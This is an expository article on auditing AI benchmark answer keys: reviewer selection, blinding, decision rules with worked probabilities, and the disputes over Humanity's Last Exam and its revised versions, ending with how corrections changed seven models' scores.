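Suppose a question has two valid answers. A model that gives only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A model that gives both along with four wrong answers scores lower, with a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.5. Giving exactly the two valid answers earns an F1 of 1.

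Some graders have a third verdict, "not attempted", for responses that don't answer the question, which can create another loophole. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark modelled on SimpleQA, reports that SimpleQA's original grading instructions handled hedged answers and numeric ranges poorly. The grader also marked some irrelevant or garbled responses as "not attempted" when they should have counted as wrong. *KoSimpleQA* added examples of these mistakes to the judge's instructions. Such errors matter most when a scoring rule penalises wrong answers more heavily than missing ones.

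Requiring one answer can rule out the most helpful response, which for the March question may be "7, or 6 if you leave out both dates." A benchmark of factual knowledge can reduce this problem by letting the model explain its assumption and then give one final answer on a separate line. The grader scores only that line, but if someone disputes the verdict, a reviewer can check the explanation to see which reading the model used. A benchmark that tests how well a model handles unclear requests should grade the explanation too.

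## Choosing and instructing reviewers

The same disputed item can get different verdicts depending on who reviews it and what they have already seen. Before a review starts, the team has to decide who qualifies as a reviewer, how many people examine each item, how long they get and what information to hold back.

### Expertise

A reviewer should be able to work out the answer without the key. Almost anyone can count the edges of a cube, but a disputed patch needs a programmer who can run it, and the appendicitis item needs a surgeon. Some items require cultural rather than technical knowledge. A team may need both an American and a Dutch reader to see that "Cheesehead" can be affectionate or insulting.

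Specialists should be free to decline items outside their field. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bioengineering questions, asked reviewers to vote only on items they were qualified to judge. A blank or "not my expertise" counted as no vote, so it couldn't make a weak item look well supported. The drawback was uneven coverage, with 2 to 12 votes per item.

Expertise can also make a reviewer too strict. An engineer whose own team always handles empty lists may fail a function that doesn't, even if the item specifies that the list will contain numbers. Reviewers need a reminder that the requirements come from the stated task and its context, not from their own working habits.

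### Independence

An item's author knows what it was supposed to mean, so they may not notice that it can be read another way. Authors also have a reason to defend their items, and a developer whose model failed an item has a reason to dispute it. Neither should vote on the item, but both can explain their views to the reviewers, preferably after the reviewers have recorded their own.

Few audits fully meet this standard. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which asks models to predict what a fictional character would do, came close by using four experts who had no part in building the benchmark. BioEVAL's reviewers came from the research groups that had contributed its questions, and they may have known who wrote an item.

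A model's maker can also influence a benchmark without supplying any reviewers. For each answer in HEART-Bench, models from three companies each wrote a draft, and experts chose one without knowing which model wrote it. They picked Gemini's draft for 497 of the 673 final items, sometimes editing it, and three Gemini models later got the three highest average scores when models had access to the character's memories. Gemini may be better at this task, which would explain both results. But the answer key may also favor models that resemble the one that drafted most of it, and hiding the models' names from the experts doesn't prevent that.

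### Number of reviewers

For a factual item, a few good reviewers are usually enough. If each is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 99.1%. Adding more reviewers helps much less if they tend to misread the question in the same way. Evidence also matters more than the number of votes, so one reviewer with an input that breaks the code can outweigh four who thought the code looked fine.

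Subjective items may have no single right answer, so they need more reviewers. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would label it toxic about 68% of the time, so two separate panels of five would disagree 43% of the time. Five ratings also give a poor estimate of how divided opinion is. The share of the panel that says "toxic" would typically miss the true 60% by about 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points for a panel of 25.

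Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used a simulation to study how a team should divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. The researchers, from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based it on real datasets in which several people had labelled each item. For every simulated item, they drew a probability for each label, β. Human ratings and the responses of model A followed these probabilities, while model B's followed a distorted version:

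γ = (1 − ε)β + εϱ

Here ϱ is random noise, and ε sets how much of it model B receives. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, the noise value is 20%, and ε is 0.3, then B labels it toxic 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55% of the time. Model A is better by design, so a good evaluation should detect the difference.

The researchers simulated designs with 100 to 50,000 total ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. They also simulated a version in which A and B behaved alike. They counted a design as reliable if that version produced an equally large gap at most 5% of the time.

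The best design depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy checks whether a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer, while total variation compares the whole split of answers. In the example, A and B both answer "toxic" more than half the time, so with many responses per item they look equally accurate. Total variation still separates them because B's 55% is further from the human 70%. The table shows results for ε = 0.3. "Best raters per item" is the number that gave the strongest evidence at the smallest sufficient total.

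| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: best raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: best raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. But the accuracy columns show that when the goal was to match a majority label, it was better to use one or two raters per item and spend the rest of the budget on more items.

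The largest numbers in the table are impractical. With 1,000 ratings in total and 120 raters per item, a team could cover only eight comments, far too few to represent online abuse. Such a design can do well in the simulation because all the simulated items come from the same distribution. Pandita and colleagues also haven't tested their advice on newly collected ratings.

The study is about comparing models on a whole dataset, and its reasoning doesn't apply to a factual dispute about one item. If ten people split six to four on whether a comment is toxic, their disagreement is useful information about the comment. But if they split that way on how many edges a cube has, four of them have probably miscounted, and asking them how they counted makes more sense than recruiting ten more people.

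### Time and training

The time allowed should depend on what the check involves. Looking up a date takes minutes, while running a patch against a large codebase can take hours. A short limit for every item, such as the five-minute limit in Humanity's Last Exam, leaves some reviewers little choice but to trust the answer key. Reviewers should be able to answer "could not check in the time", and the team can then treat that answer as an abstention and pass the item to someone with more time.

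Reviewers also need a shared standard. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had two people check summaries for "hallucinations" (claims that the source article didn't support), but let each use their own definition of the term. The two initially disagreed on 5 of 41 summaries from one benchmark and 17 of 100 from another. Some of these disagreements may have been over the definition rather than the content of the summary.

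Written criteria help, especially if they mention tempting mistakes. HEART-Bench's guideline told its original reviewers not to prefer a response for being longer, more fluent or more emotional. Solved examples can then show reviewers how to apply the criteria in practice. For SWE-bench, OpenAI also tested its recruits on problems that its engineers had already labelled. The examples should come from outside the set under review and include sound items, because reviewers who practise only on items with wrong answer keys will learn to expect wrong keys.

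The format of reviewers' replies also matters. BioEVAL's reviewers replied in seven different formats, which Ye and colleagues had to convert into votes to retain, revise or remove. They counted an answer with no comment as a vote to retain the item. That is reasonable if the answer matched the key, but a different answer would have suggested a problem with the item.

### Anchoring and blinding

Anchoring is the tendency to favor an answer one has already seen. Suppose an item asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and a hidden test expects 3 for the list 5, 5, 3. A reviewer who has seen the test may assume that repeated numbers count once, and fail a function that returns 5. But a reviewer working from the question alone might sort the list from largest to smallest, take the second number, and also get 5.

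An answer key, an automated verdict, a colleague's opinion, or the knowledge that every strong model failed the item can anchor a reviewer. Once anchored, even a careful, honest reviewer tends to ask whether the answer in front of them is defensible, which is an easier test to pass than whether they would have reached it themselves.

Blinding means withholding this information. Reviewers can record a verdict before opening the answer key and revise it afterwards. Keeping both verdicts shows how often seeing the key changed their verdicts.

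Three audits from 2026 each hid different information. The third is in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can identify their own limits.

| | Peng and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 176, spread across characters and life stages | The 20 that fewest models passed and 20 that all models passed | 420, from six experiments |
| Reviewers | Three outside experts, plus an adjudicator | Experts from 17 groups in the project | The benchmark's author |
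| Hidden information | The answer key, except from the adjudicator | How models had performed on each item | The automated scores |

In HEART-Bench, all three experts chose the key on 157 of the 176 items (89.2%). This is good evidence that people can reach the keys independently, since three people guessing at random among four options would all pick the key less than 2% of the time. On the other 19 items, two of the three experts chose the key, and the adjudicator upheld it every time after comparing it with the alternatives.

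The adjudicator's 19 decisions add little to the audit. The adjudicator knew which option was the key, so anchoring could explain the decisions, and a majority vote of the three blinded experts would have given the same result. The experts had to choose the single most likely response, so the audit can't show whether a second option was acceptable. If one was, it would most likely be among the 19 dissenting choices.

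The audit also does not establish that the answer follows from the information a model is given. Four psychology students working from the same information as the models matched the key on 80.8% of 150 items. Some of their misses may be ordinary mistakes, but others may have occurred because the key depends on details of the character that the models are not given.

Peng and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 screen all 673 items with the key visible. It found no problems, although at least one blinded expert had rejected the key on 10.8% of the audited items. The model was checking its own work, since it had earlier selected the wrong options for these questions.

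In BioEVAL, Ye and colleagues shuffled hard and easy items together because reviewers who know that nearly every model failed an item will look for a flaw, and with enough effort can usually find one. The reviewers called for changes to 16 of the 20 hard items and 5 of the 20 easy ones (p = 0.0012). They often cited ambiguous wording, vague superlatives such as "least important", or several defensible answers.

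The easy items serve as a comparison, which OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro lacked because its engineers saw only tasks that a filter had flagged. They also show that a question can need rewording even when all 21 models' answers match the key.

But 16 of 20 isn't a count of proven faults, because an item went back for revision whenever reviewers were too divided, and 36% of the votes on the hard items were for leaving them alone. The audit also can't be used to estimate the fault rate for the whole benchmark, since nobody reviewed the 340 questions of medium difficulty. For the easy items, Ye and colleagues took the first 20 of the 31 qualifying questions in an order based on the contributing labs' names, so even those weren't a random sample.

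In MIRROR, Wang labelled the 420 items without seeing the automated scores and agreed with them on 89.8%. Wang then compared the two sets of labels and attributed 40 disagreements to the program failing to extract the response correctly, one to an ambiguous item and one to a labelling error.

The paper's "genuine error rate" of 0.24% comes from the unblinded pass, which was done by someone with an interest in the result. It also excludes parsing errors, even though a program that misreads a response can easily give it the wrong verdict. The 89.8% figure is a better guide to how closely a person and the grader agree.

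To check whether the labels depended on one person's judgement, Wang also had five people label 600 items under blinded conditions. All five agreed on 85.5% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two reviewers, was 0.851. Different people would therefore mostly give the same labels, but agreement among the five doesn't rule out a mistake they all shared.

### Reviewers who see the models' reasons

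By contrast, Atasoy and colleagues showed their reviewers everything. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from the QAGS-C and SummEval benchmarks for unsupported claims. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found. An item was disputed if the two models and the benchmark's label did not all agree.

Two of the paper's authors reviewed all 41 disputed items in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They could see the original label and both models' reasons and quotations, but not each other's decisions. The new labels made both models look better:

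| | QAGS-C, before | QAGS-C, after | SummEval, before | SummEval, after (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and both models agree | 82.55% | 88.93% | 84.75% | 92.37% |
| GPT-5 Mini accuracy | 85.96% | 90.21% | 88.66% | 91.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash accuracy | 87.66% | 96.17% | 86.89% | 90.69% |

The SummEval estimates assume that the 142 unreviewed disputes would have turned out like the 100 reviewed ones.

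The reviewers relabelled only the items on which the original label and the two models did not all agree, so their changes could raise agreement among the three but not lower it. They would have missed any mistake that all three shared.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models on 15 of 21 items in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. Across the two benchmarks, they agreed on 43 of 44 items where the models flagged a passage as unsupported, but on only 27 of 40 where the models marked the summary as fine.

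The models' quotations may have directed reviewers to real errors that the original annotators had overlooked. They may instead have persuaded reviewers to accept doubtful accusations, because a specific accusation is hard to dismiss, especially when "hallucination" has no agreed definition. Both would produce the same new labels, so we can't tell from the study which happened. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and quotations can influence reviewers.

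The tie-break also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussing an item, the final label was the majority among their two labels, the two models' labels and the original. Because the reviewers were split, the models' label was adopted whenever both models disagreed with the original. The tie-break can't explain most of the changes, because the reviewers had agreed from the start on all but 5 of the 41 items and 17 of the 100.

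A randomised comparison could test whether the models' reasons correct reviewers or merely persuade them. Half the reviewers would see the reasons, and some items would have a known answer that the reasons argued against. If the reasons helped reviewers find real errors but rarely led them to accept false claims of error, that would be evidence that the reasons correct reviewers.

### An instruction sheet for one disputed item

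This invented sheet uses the second-largest-number item. The reviewer gets Part 2 only after submitting Part 1.

**Before you start**

- Take this item only if you can read and run Python. Decline it if you helped write the benchmark or work for a company whose model it tests.
- Allow 20 minutes. If that isn't enough, choose "could not check" and say what you would need.
- Judge the response against the task as written. Ignore its style and length, and don't discuss it with other reviewers until everyone has submitted both parts.

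**Two solved examples**

- *Task: count the vowels in a word.* The response returns 1 for "Apple" because it ignores capital letters. **Fail.** The evidence is the input "Apple", which should give 2.
- *Task: join a first name and a last name with a space.* The response returns "Ada Lovelace", but the test expects "Lovelace Ada". **Pass.** Nothing in the task asks for the last name first.

**Part 1: the task and the response**

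Task: "Write a function `second_largest(numbers)` that returns the second-largest number in a list. The list will contain at least two different numbers."

Response: `def second_largest(numbers): return sorted(numbers)[-2]`

1. Write down what the task asks for. If a careful programmer could read it another way, write that down too.
2. Choose at least three lists, including one with a repeated number. Write down the result you expect for each before running the code.
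3. Run the code and record what it returns.
4. Choose pass, fail, "depends on the reading" or "could not check", and give your evidence. Submit this part.

**Part 2: the test and the automated verdict**

The test expects `second_largest([5, 5, 3])` to return 3. The response returned 5, so the grader failed it.

5. Does the task state or clearly imply what the test requires? Quote the words that do.
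6. Choose an outcome for the item: keep, widen the accepted set, repair, remove or undecided.
7. If you have changed your verdict from Part 1, name the fact that changed it. "The test expects 3" is not enough.

A good reviewer would choose "depends on the reading" in Part 1, because the second-largest number in 5, 5, 3 is 5 if repeats count separately and 3 if they don't. The phrase "at least two different numbers" suggests the second reading, under which a list such as 5, 5 would have no answer, but it doesn't rule out the first. In Part 2, the reviewer could accept both answers or reword the item to ask for "the second-largest distinct value".

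## Settling disagreements between reviewers

Three programmers could carefully follow the instruction sheet for `second_largest` and still disagree, with one choosing "pass", another "fail" and the third "depends on the reading". The team running the review then needs a rule for turning three opinions into one decision. It should choose the rule before anyone votes, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule gives the result it prefers.

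### Decision rules

| Rule | How it works | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single objection | One reviewer can flag the item | Good items are plentiful and a bad one does real harm | Losing many sound items |
| Majority | More than half must object | The question is factual and the reviewers are equally qualified | Outvoting the one person who knows the answer |
| Unanimity | Every reviewer must object | The change is drastic, such as reversing a long-published key | Leaving most flaws in place |
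| Senior adjudicator | A more experienced person decides split cases | Reviewers differ in expertise or cite conflicting evidence | One person's mistake becomes final |
| Discussion to consensus | Reviewers exchange reasons until they agree | One reviewer may know something the others don't | The most persistent person wins |
| Author's reply | The item's author answers the objection before the reviewers decide | The answer depends on specialised work | The author talks reviewers out of a correct objection |

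Many reviews combine these methods. In its 2024 review of SWE-bench, OpenAI could let a single objection remove a problem because it had far more problems than it needed. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI publicly alleged faults in a benchmark already in wide use, so the second team's recheck of every reported fault was worth the extra work.

The written rule should specify what happens to an item when reviewers split. "Unanimity" on its own is ambiguous, because requiring every reviewer to approve an item lets any one of them reject it. The rule also has to cover reviewers who answer "could not check". If two of three give this answer and the third objects, the one objection is a majority of the votes cast but only a third of the panel. Finding another reviewer is safer than letting one vote decide.

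### The arithmetic for three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers judge an item independently, and each objects with probability *p*. The chance that the item gets flagged is:

- any single objection: 1 − (1 − *p*)³
- majority: 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³
- unanimity: *p*³

If each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound item 10% of the time and spots a real flaw 70% of the time, the rules perform as follows:

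| Rule | Sound items flagged | Real flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 10% | 70% |
| Any single objection | 27.1% | 97.3% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% | 34.3% |

A majority of three reviewers does better than one reviewer in both columns. The any-objection rule catches nearly every flaw, but it also raises many false alarms because most items are sound. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 150 flawed ones, it would flag about 146 flawed items and 230 sound ones. A majority rule would flag about 118 flawed items and 24 sound ones, leaving 32 flawed items in the benchmark instead of four.

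A single objection is therefore a better reason to re-examine an item than to remove it. Suppose an adjudicator re-examines all 376 flagged items and correctly judges 90% of the flawed ones and 90% of the sound ones. The team would then remove about 131 flawed items and 23 sound ones. That is more flawed items than the majority rule removes, with the same loss of sound ones. This requires 376 extra reviews, which would probably be harder than average.

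A team on a tight budget can get the majority result with fewer judgements by asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. In the same example, the first two would disagree on about 216 items, so the review would take about 2,216 judgements instead of 3,000.

The any-objection rule also gets stricter as more people vote. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound items, a sound item has a 19% chance of drawing at least one objection with two reviewers and a 72% chance with twelve. BioEVAL's items received between 2 and 12 votes each, so this rule would have penalised the items with the most votes.

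### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All of these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers make errors independently. In practice, reviewers may have learned from the same textbook, searched the same database or misread the same phrase.

We can model this simply by assuming that the three reviewers all object or all approve on half of the items and judge independently on the other half. Each reviewer's own error rates stay the same. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of sound items flagged and the second is the share of real flaws caught.

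| Rule | Independent | Alike on half of the items | Alike on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single objection | 27.1% / 97.3% | 18.6% / 83.7% | 10% / 70% |
| Majority | 2.8% / 78.4% | 6.4% / 74.2% | 10% / 70% |
| Unanimity | 0.1% / 34.3% | 5.1% / 52.2% | 10% / 70% |

As reviewers become more alike, the rules perform more like a single reviewer. The any-objection rule declines the most at catching flaws, missing 16% of them instead of 3%. A unanimous objection is also much weaker evidence of a flaw, because these three reviewers would all object to a sound item about once in 20 times, compared with once in 1,000 for three independent reviewers.

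Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to see. Suppose each of three reviewers spots 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones, and a quarter of all flaws are subtle. Each reviewer catches 70% of flaws overall, but the any-objection rule catches only 82%, and a majority rule 74%. Most of the missed flaws are subtle, and a few more reviewers with the same background would not find many of them.

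A team can measure the overlap by mixing in items that it already knows to be sound. When two reviewers each object to 10% of 200 such items, they should both object to about 1%, or two items, if their errors are independent. In the half-alike model, they would both object to 5.5%, or eleven items.

The best remedy for shared errors is to recruit reviewers who would make different mistakes, such as a pharmacist and a chemist for a question about drug storage. It also helps to read the reviewers' reasons. If three reviewers object because of the same sentence in a manual, someone should check that sentence before the team counts their objections as three separate votes.

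### Discussion and adjudication

Voting works badly when only one reviewer knows the deciding fact. Suppose two of three biologists object to an item because they can find no support for its answer key, and the third knows an old paper that reports that result. The group would reject the item in a vote but keep it after a discussion, because the other two could read the paper.

Reviewers should argue from evidence that everyone can check, such as a published paper. "Anyone in my field knows this" may be true, but the other reviewers can't tell whether the person saying it is knowledgeable or just confident. A sensible procedure is for reviewers to vote separately, exchange anonymous written reasons, and vote again. An adjudicator then rules on any items that still split the reviewers and records the evidence that decided each one. If there is no such evidence, the adjudicator should mark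 the item "undecided". Open-ended discussion is risky because it favours whoever has the most time or the most at stake, who is often the item's author.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The choice of rule was central to a 2025 dispute over the answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam. The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and a later version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describe how the organisers chose the questions.

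Contributors first tried their questions on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times, mainly to help the contributor improve it. That left about 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and expert reviewers approved the final 2,500 public questions and a private set.

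The reviewers' instructions called for questions with one objectively correct answer. But Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Verifying a research-level solution usually takes longer, so in many cases only the question's author had checked the answer. Authors also had good reasons to want their questions accepted, since the organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted.

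Selecting questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. As a rough example, suppose the 70,000 attempts were all separate questions and 3% of them, or 2,100, had wrong keys. If the models failed all 2,100, those questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that went forward. A low error rate among question writers could therefore become a high one in the benchmark unless reviewers caught the mistakes, and they had little time to do so.

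The organisers acknowledged this limit and opened a bug bounty after release. They checked each report by hand, asking the question's author where appropriate. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the organisers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool.

### The FutureHouse audit

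FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, audited the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions after finding many of them puzzling. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), independent experts and Crow, an agent based on FutureHouse's open-source PaperQA2, compared the answers and explanations for 321 text-only questions with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question.

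FutureHouse's more exact figure for contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. That margin doesn't cover any consistent bias in how Crow or the experts read the literature. A developer whose agent struggles with a benchmark also has a reason to find fault with it, although FutureHouse published examples that anyone can check. FutureHouse then released a vetted subset called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, which The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also reports.

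FutureHouse blamed how the organisers had selected questions. It argued that rewarding question writers for stumping models, with only a brief check of the answer, had encouraged trick questions that confused even the people who wrote and reviewed them. Three of its examples each call for a different kind of adjudication.

One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, and the question's author cited a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the chapter as applying the one-hour limit to single-dose vials and not to ampoules, whose contents should be used immediately. An independent expert agreed with FutureHouse. This dispute is about what is written in a document, so a qualified pharmacist can settle it by reading the relevant passage,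 and the number of people on each side hardly matters.

Another question asked which of several foods adult snakeflies "have been recorded feeding on". The listed answer was nectar. The question's writer said that several papers recorded this, and that three of the other options were species from New Zealand, where snakeflies don't live. FutureHouse found papers that reported snakeflies' relatives eating nectar, but none that reported snakeflies doing so. Its objection rests on not having found such a paper, so a single one could refute it. The question's writer is the obvious person to ask for one.

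A third question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of this artificial element. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published tables of the Earth's noble gases. The question's author was presumably counting every element in the noble-gas column of the periodic table. More evidence about oganesson wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what "noble gas on Earth" covers. The item needs new wording or a wider set of accepted answers.

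### The makers' estimates

The benchmark's makers had run two audits of their own before release, each of 200 sampled questions. They hired students from leading American universities to solve the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The first audit found common sources of problems, such as open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounding, and authors whose submissions reviewers often rejected. The makers removed or revised similar questions, then audited a new sample. They put the final "expert disagreement rate" for the public set at 15.4%.

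That would be about 385 of the 2,500 questions. If the estimate comes from the second sample alone, its 95% interval is roughly 11% to 21%. The word "expert" also overstates the auditors' qualifications, since they were students working on questions meant to stump specialists. They may have objected to correct answers they didn't understand, or missed errors a specialist would have caught.

After FutureHouse's audit, the benchmark's makers carried out another review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several reviewers examined them, and the question writers could reply. The disagreement rate was about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question.

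| Estimate | Questions | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Makers, main audit | Whole public set | A student's objection, after discussion with organisers and authors | 15.4% |
| Makers, targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews and the author's reply | About 18% |
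| Makers, stricter rule | Same as above | One dissenting reviewer | About 25% |

Comparing 29% with 15.4% is misleading because the second figure includes mathematics and physics. The targeted review is closer to FutureHouse's in subject matter, though it also covered health. The choice of decision rule could explain about seven of the 11 points between 29% and 18%. Differences in the questions, the reviewers and the definition of an error could easily explain the rest.

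### Which estimate is closer to the truth?

Phan and colleagues argue that a single dissenter is often wrong about questions this specialised. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of important evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the answer. If a single objection had been enough to record a question as faulty, those sound questions would have been recorded that way. But the one reviewer who knows of the old paper may also be the one who objects, and a majority vote would then keep a wrong key. Sharing the evidence before the final decision deals with both cases.

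The makers also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. This is a fair reply to an audit that treats a failed search as a sign of error, but a weaker one to FutureHouse's 29% figure, which covers answers that published papers contradict. If only the question's author can verify an answer, people who use the benchmark have to trust the author. The author could give the organisers the experimental record, or another laboratory could confirm the result. Without either, the question belongs among the undecided items, which HLE-Verified, a later revision of the benchmark, keeps separate.

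In the *Nature* version, the makers add that some outside reviewers misunderstood multiple-choice questions that ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, and looked for sources that would establish the answer on its own. This reply works when the question does ask for the best option. But the snakefly question asks what scientists have "recorded", so its answer key needs an actual record, however implausible the other options are.

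Finally, the makers argue that experts often disagree about health and medicine, and that other well-known benchmarks have similar disagreement rates. That may be true, but it doesn't make any particular answer key correct. Real disagreement among specialists is a reason to leave a question out of a benchmark whose instructions require a single objective answer.

Human reviewers under a similar rule produced a similar figure, 25%, which shows that FutureHouse's result was not an artefact of using an AI agent. But it doesn't show that 18% is the true error rate. The two figures differ because the final process overruled the objections to about 7 in every 100 questions. If all those decisions were right, 18% is the better estimate, but if authors talked reviewers out of some correct objections, the true rate is somewhere between 18% and 25%.

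### Letting authors defend their items

Excluding authors would discard sound items, because an author may be the only person who knows where an answer came from. But an author may also have a prize, a co-authorship or a reputation at stake. In the makers' main audit, the discussion had to end in consensus, and it included both authors and organisers who wanted a large and credible benchmark. A student auditor has little to gain by holding out against a professor who won't concede.

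In the earlier example, flagging an item when any one of three independent reviewers objected caught 97.3% of flaws, compared with 78.4% when a majority had to object. If authors can reply to every objection and persuade reviewers to withdraw more than about 19% of the correct ones, the review will catch fewer flaws than a simple majority vote without replies. It will still catch more if the replies mostly clear up false alarms.

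Some limits on the author's role reduce the danger:

- The author replies once, in writing, and has no vote.
- The reply must contain something another person can check, such as a page reference, a calculation or experimental data.
- The original objector answers the reply, and then someone who took no part in the exchange decides.
- If the author can't be reached or has no evidence to offer, the objection stands until someone else finds some.

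The team should also keep the votes from before and after the reply. The makers' 25% and 18% are useful together because they show how much the later stages of the review changed the result. Publishing the withdrawn objections with the evidence used to answer them would be even more useful, because outsiders could then judge whether the authors had been right.

### HLE-Diamond

In the *Nature* version, the makers also planned HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions. A smaller set, HLE-Diamond, appeared in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, describes it as a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam and has replaced the original with it in its main index. Its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, specifies 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, with open answers that an LLM judge compares with the key. The guide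 doesn't explain how the questions were selected, so it gives no decision rule or remaining error rate to compare with the 15.4%.

When only 1,000 of 2,500 questions will be kept, the rule for removing disputed ones can be very strict. Suppose 385 of the original questions are flawed, and three independent reviewers with the error rates from the earlier example examine them all. Removing every question that any reviewer objects to would leave about 1,550, of which about ten would be flawed. Removing only those that a majority objects to would leave about 2,140, with 83 flawed. Either pool is large enough for a set of 1,000, so there would be little reason to accept the extra flaws under the majority rule.

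A strict rule would also change what the benchmark covers. Reviewers are most likely to object to answers they can't confirm, including those that rest on a contributor's unpublished experiments. Humanity's Last Exam included such questions to test knowledge that isn't readily available online. Keeping only the questions nobody disputes would make the answer key more reliable, but the benchmark would probably test less of that knowledge.

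## What human corrections do to scores and rankings

Correcting a benchmark can change every model's score without changing which model is best. One revision of Humanity's Last Exam raised the scores of seven models by 8 to 12 points each and left their order almost the same. But a revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second. Whether the order changes depends on how close the models' scores are and on whether the faulty items lowered some scores more than others.

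### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They work at Alibaba, some on the Qwen team, which develops the company's language models.

In the first stage, they tried to establish which items were sound as published. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer key and the author's explanation. Several AI models also each attempted the question eight times, and an LLM judge compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's own reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and approved an item only if they found the question and the key sound. They approved 668 items.

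The second stage dealt with items that looked faulty but repairable. Two outside teams separately corrected each item's question, then its explanation, then its answer. Models also proposed corrections. Alibaba's reviewers chose or combined the proposals, changing as little as possible and preserving what the item was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained undecided, and Zhai and colleagues published them with notes on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

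Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which graders ignore, so the revisions corrected fewer than 46% of the keys. In one medical item where the key did change, a patient had a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, and the new one places it in the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

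Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions, using only items without images and averaging five attempts per item. Their results table covers seven models. "Changed items" are those with a new question or key.

| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Gain | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | +7.8 | 19.0% | 48.9% |
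| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | +7.9 | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | +10.0 | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | +8.8 | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | +8.2 | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | +11.5 | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | +9.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% |

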